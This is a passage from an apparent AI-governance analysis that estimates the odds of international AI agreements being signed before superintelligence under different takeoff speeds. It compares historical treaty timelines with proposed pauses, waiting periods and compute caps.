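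Lifland narrowed the range in an interview with AXRP, giving a median takeoff of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. The last column of the table also allows six months between signature and effect, which Guest thought would probably be enough.

| Serious talks begin | Signed before superintelligence, from the bands alone | With the interview figures | In effect before superintelligence |
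|---|---|---|---|
| At the Automated Coder | 10–47% | 25–43% | 22–41% |
| One year earlier | 22–57% | 33–51% | 29–46% |
| Two years earlier | 37–68% | 45–64% | 39–57% |

Most of the chance in the first row comes from slow takeoffs. Without a head start, the chance of a signature is at most 0.05% in a fast takeoff and at most 25% in a moderate one. A two-year head start raises those chances to 5–25% and 25–70%, respectively. Early talks therefore matter most in fast and moderate takeoffs.

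All of these figures assume that governments negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, which reduces the 25–43% range to 10–17% and the range for a two-year head start to 18–26%.

### Newer evidence on takeoff

The December 2025 odds are a year old. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

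The update doesn't give new odds for the three bands, but it does affect how much of a head start governments could have. An Automated Coder comes before AI that can replace all the researchers, so if the forecast is right, governments that began talks today would have about a year at most. A two-year head start would now require a slowdown.

Takeoffs that start early may also be faster, as they tend to be in the AI Futures Model. Suppose the odds of fast, moderate and slow takeoffs were 50%, 30% and 20%. If talks began when the Automated Coder arrived, the chance of signing an agreement in time would fall from 10–47% to 5–27%, using the bands alone.

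There are good reasons not to replace the older odds completely. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report covers the automation of AI research and isn't evidence that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. That step might require data from other fields, which companies can't collect just by running more experiments. If so, AI research could be automated in 2027 and a slow takeoff could still follow.

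*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Project's model to reflect a similar concern, so that AI learns only slowly to judge whether a good test result means a model is really better. AI then beats top experts across the board in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if that judgment improves as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes. That 20-month difference is almost as long as New START took from first talks to entry into force, and it depends on a single guess about a skill that is hard to measure.

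The assumption that talks and takeoff are unrelated could be wrong. Rapid AI progress might frighten governments into negotiating faster. But it might also come before they have opened talks, or persuade the leading country that it is about to win and has less reason to negotiate.

### What fits in each band

Guest's estimate was for a demanding agreement on training, but simpler instruments have taken much less time. The table assumes that governments start at the Automated Coder, and each cell gives the case its answer is based on.

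| Instrument | Fast takeoff (under one year) | Moderate (one to three years) | Slow (over three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes, if it lasts about nine months. Washington–Moscow hotline, 1962–63: 8½ months from proposal to opening | Yes, with permanent staff. Risk reduction centers, 1985–88: about 2½ years | Yes, with new equipment. Satellite circuits, 1971–78: over 6 years |
| Parallel announcements | Yes. Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92: 9 months | Yes, but they may not last. Nuclear test halt, 1958–61: almost 3 years | Uncertain without checks. The 1991 pledges have lasted 35 years, at least in part |
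| Security Council resolution | Yes, if no permanent member vetoes it. Terrorist financing, 2001: 17 days | Yes. Resolution 1540, 2003–04: 7 months | Yes, with patchy compliance. Resolution 1540: about half of the measures in place after 12 years |
| Allied export controls | Barely. First round, 2022–23: 9½ to 11 months | Yes. Second Dutch round, 2023–24: almost 11 months | Yes, with time to close gaps. Rented chips, 2022–26: 4 years |
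| Pause with crude checks | Only if inspectors are ready. Iran interim deal, 2013–14: 10 months | Probably. New START, 2009–11: 2 years to first inspection | Yes, if it holds. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after 2 years 4 months |
| Hardware-verified treaty | No. New START, 2009–11: 21 months, using familiar inspections | Only near the three-year end. Joint Verification Experiment, 1987–90: 2½ years to agreed rules | Yes, if it lasts long enough. INF Treaty, 1981–88: 6 years 8 months to first inspection |

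The answers for fast takeoffs are a little generous, because several of the measures they include take most of a year. In a six-month takeoff, governments could make announcements or pass a resolution, but at past speeds they wouldn't finish a hotline or a round of export controls.

The agreements that are quickest to make also restrict the parties least. The quickest one that could directly stop the leading companies is a pair of announcements, with no way to check them. A pause with crude checks is the next quickest. Whether governments could arrange one in under a year depends mostly on whether they had already trained inspectors and agreed on a list of data centers.

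### Buying time with a quicker measure

Governments that can't finish a treaty in time could first agree on something smaller that gives them more time. The interim deal with Iran did this, and negotiators finished the full deal 18 months after the interim one took effect. For AI, the time gained would depend on what companies stopped doing.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, as reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

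Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company that waits six weeks can lose much of its lead without delaying the whole field. Anthropic's competitors hadn't agreed to wait, and Anthropic itself continued its research during the delay and could apply whatever it learned to the postponed training run.

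If every leading company joined a six-week pause in both training and research, no company would lose ground to another, and there would be few new ideas to use afterwards. The pause would delay progress by about six weeks, which is 14 to 21 times the delay in the model, though the actual delay would be somewhat shorter because factories would keep making chips and some people might keep working in secret.

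Forecasters have also modeled measures weaker than a pause. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

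*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. An independent auditor would verify how each company used its compute. In the paper's example, a company that starts with 64% of its compute going into making AI more capable would have to move most of that compute to serving customers and to other work, including safety.

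| Measure | Milestone | Modeled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
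| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3½ to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they could share the same mistakes. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, slightly favors the cap over the waiting period but suggests combining them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period may do more in the long run.

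In the worked example, an extra 126 days raises the chance of a signature in time by about two percentage points, and an extra year raises it by about eight. Anthropic's two to three days make no noticeable difference. Governments would need to add about three and a half years to a six-month takeoff to get even odds of a signature in time, far more than any measure in the table provides. An interim measure would therefore have to either stop most research or lead to stricter measures. Larsen and Dean likewise think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a longer-lasting regime, such as Plan A or the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues.

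### Who would pause first

Governments and companies disagree about whether anyone should stop before there is a deal. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. A joint pause would ease that pressure, but someone has to propose it, and a rival may wait to see whether the proposer stops.

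Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Amodei does want a slower pace and coordination with China on safety.

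The American lead limits how long the United States could pause alone. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is about as long as it took to open the hotline or bring the Iran interim deal into effect, but well short of the 21 months New START took. If the lead is six months, a complete American pause might give negotiators time to agree only on a rough mutual pause.

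A partial slowdown could last longer than a complete pause. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, extra compute means more researchers running more experiments at once, so the United States might slow down and still recover its lead later. Parrack notes that this could fail if, for example, China pools its compute when the United States can't, or export controls break down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal.

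Some people think there isn't enough time to wait for governments. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a very strong slowdown within 6 to 12 months. It recommends pressing AI companies and California to act, and turning to Congress or the Trump administration only after a much worse incident than the Hugging Face break-in. Companies made their 2023 promises to the White House in 11 weeks, but a pause would require them to give up far more, and neither a few companies nor California can make an agreement with China.

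### If the point of no return comes first

So far, the deadline in this calculation has been superintelligence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the point of no return separately from the arrival of powerful AI, the moment people stop playing a real part in AI research, and a visible takeover. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistic that people could pass the point of no return during 2027.

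If the point of no return came halfway through every takeoff, the chance of a signature in time would fall from 25–43% to 14–34%, assuming talks began at the Automated Coder. It would not fall further because some takeoffs are very long, and half of a ten-year takeoff still leaves five years for talks. A two-year takeoff would leave only one year, and the chance would drop from 5% to 0.05%.

Theft could also bring the deadline forward. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trained an automated researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe, and perhaps the model itself. Countries could still reach an agreement afterwards, but the companies' existing models would already be dangerous, so a ban on new training runs would leave much of the danger.

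Negotiators won't know the deadline in advance, so they can't simply pick the best agreement that fits. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan can't depend on having time beyond 2027, and also needs a fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. For diplomacy, this favors working on a quick pause and a slower treaty at the same time. Governments that worked only on the treaty would have nothing ready for a fast takeoff, and a slow takeoff could outlast a pause.

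### If fear speeds up the talks

The worked example could also be too pessimistic, because Guest's estimate makes only a small allowance for urgency, and negotiators have never faced a danger in which a few months might decide the outcome.

If talks began at the Automated Coder, a lower median with the same distribution shape would change the chance of a signature before superintelligence as follows.

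| Median time to signature | Chance of a signature in time |
|---|---|
| 4 years (Guest's estimate) | 25–43% |
| 2 years | 43–60% |
| 1 year (about New START's pace) | 59–84% |

Halving the length of the talks helps about as much as starting two years early. Negotiating at New START's pace helps more than either, but even at that pace, the chance of signing an agreement during a fast takeoff is at most 50%.

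Leaders may also become frightened late. If that happened six months into the takeoff and they then took a median of one year to reach agreement, the chance of success would be 49–68% instead of 59–84%. In a fast takeoff it would be no more than 5%. An early scare would leave more time to reach agreement, but it would probably be milder and might persuade fewer people.

Fear shortens the work of verification less than it shortens talks. If the talks took three months and the verification equipment then took another 18, an agreement that depended on the equipment would take 21 months to start working. The same leaders could start a pause with crude checks much sooner.
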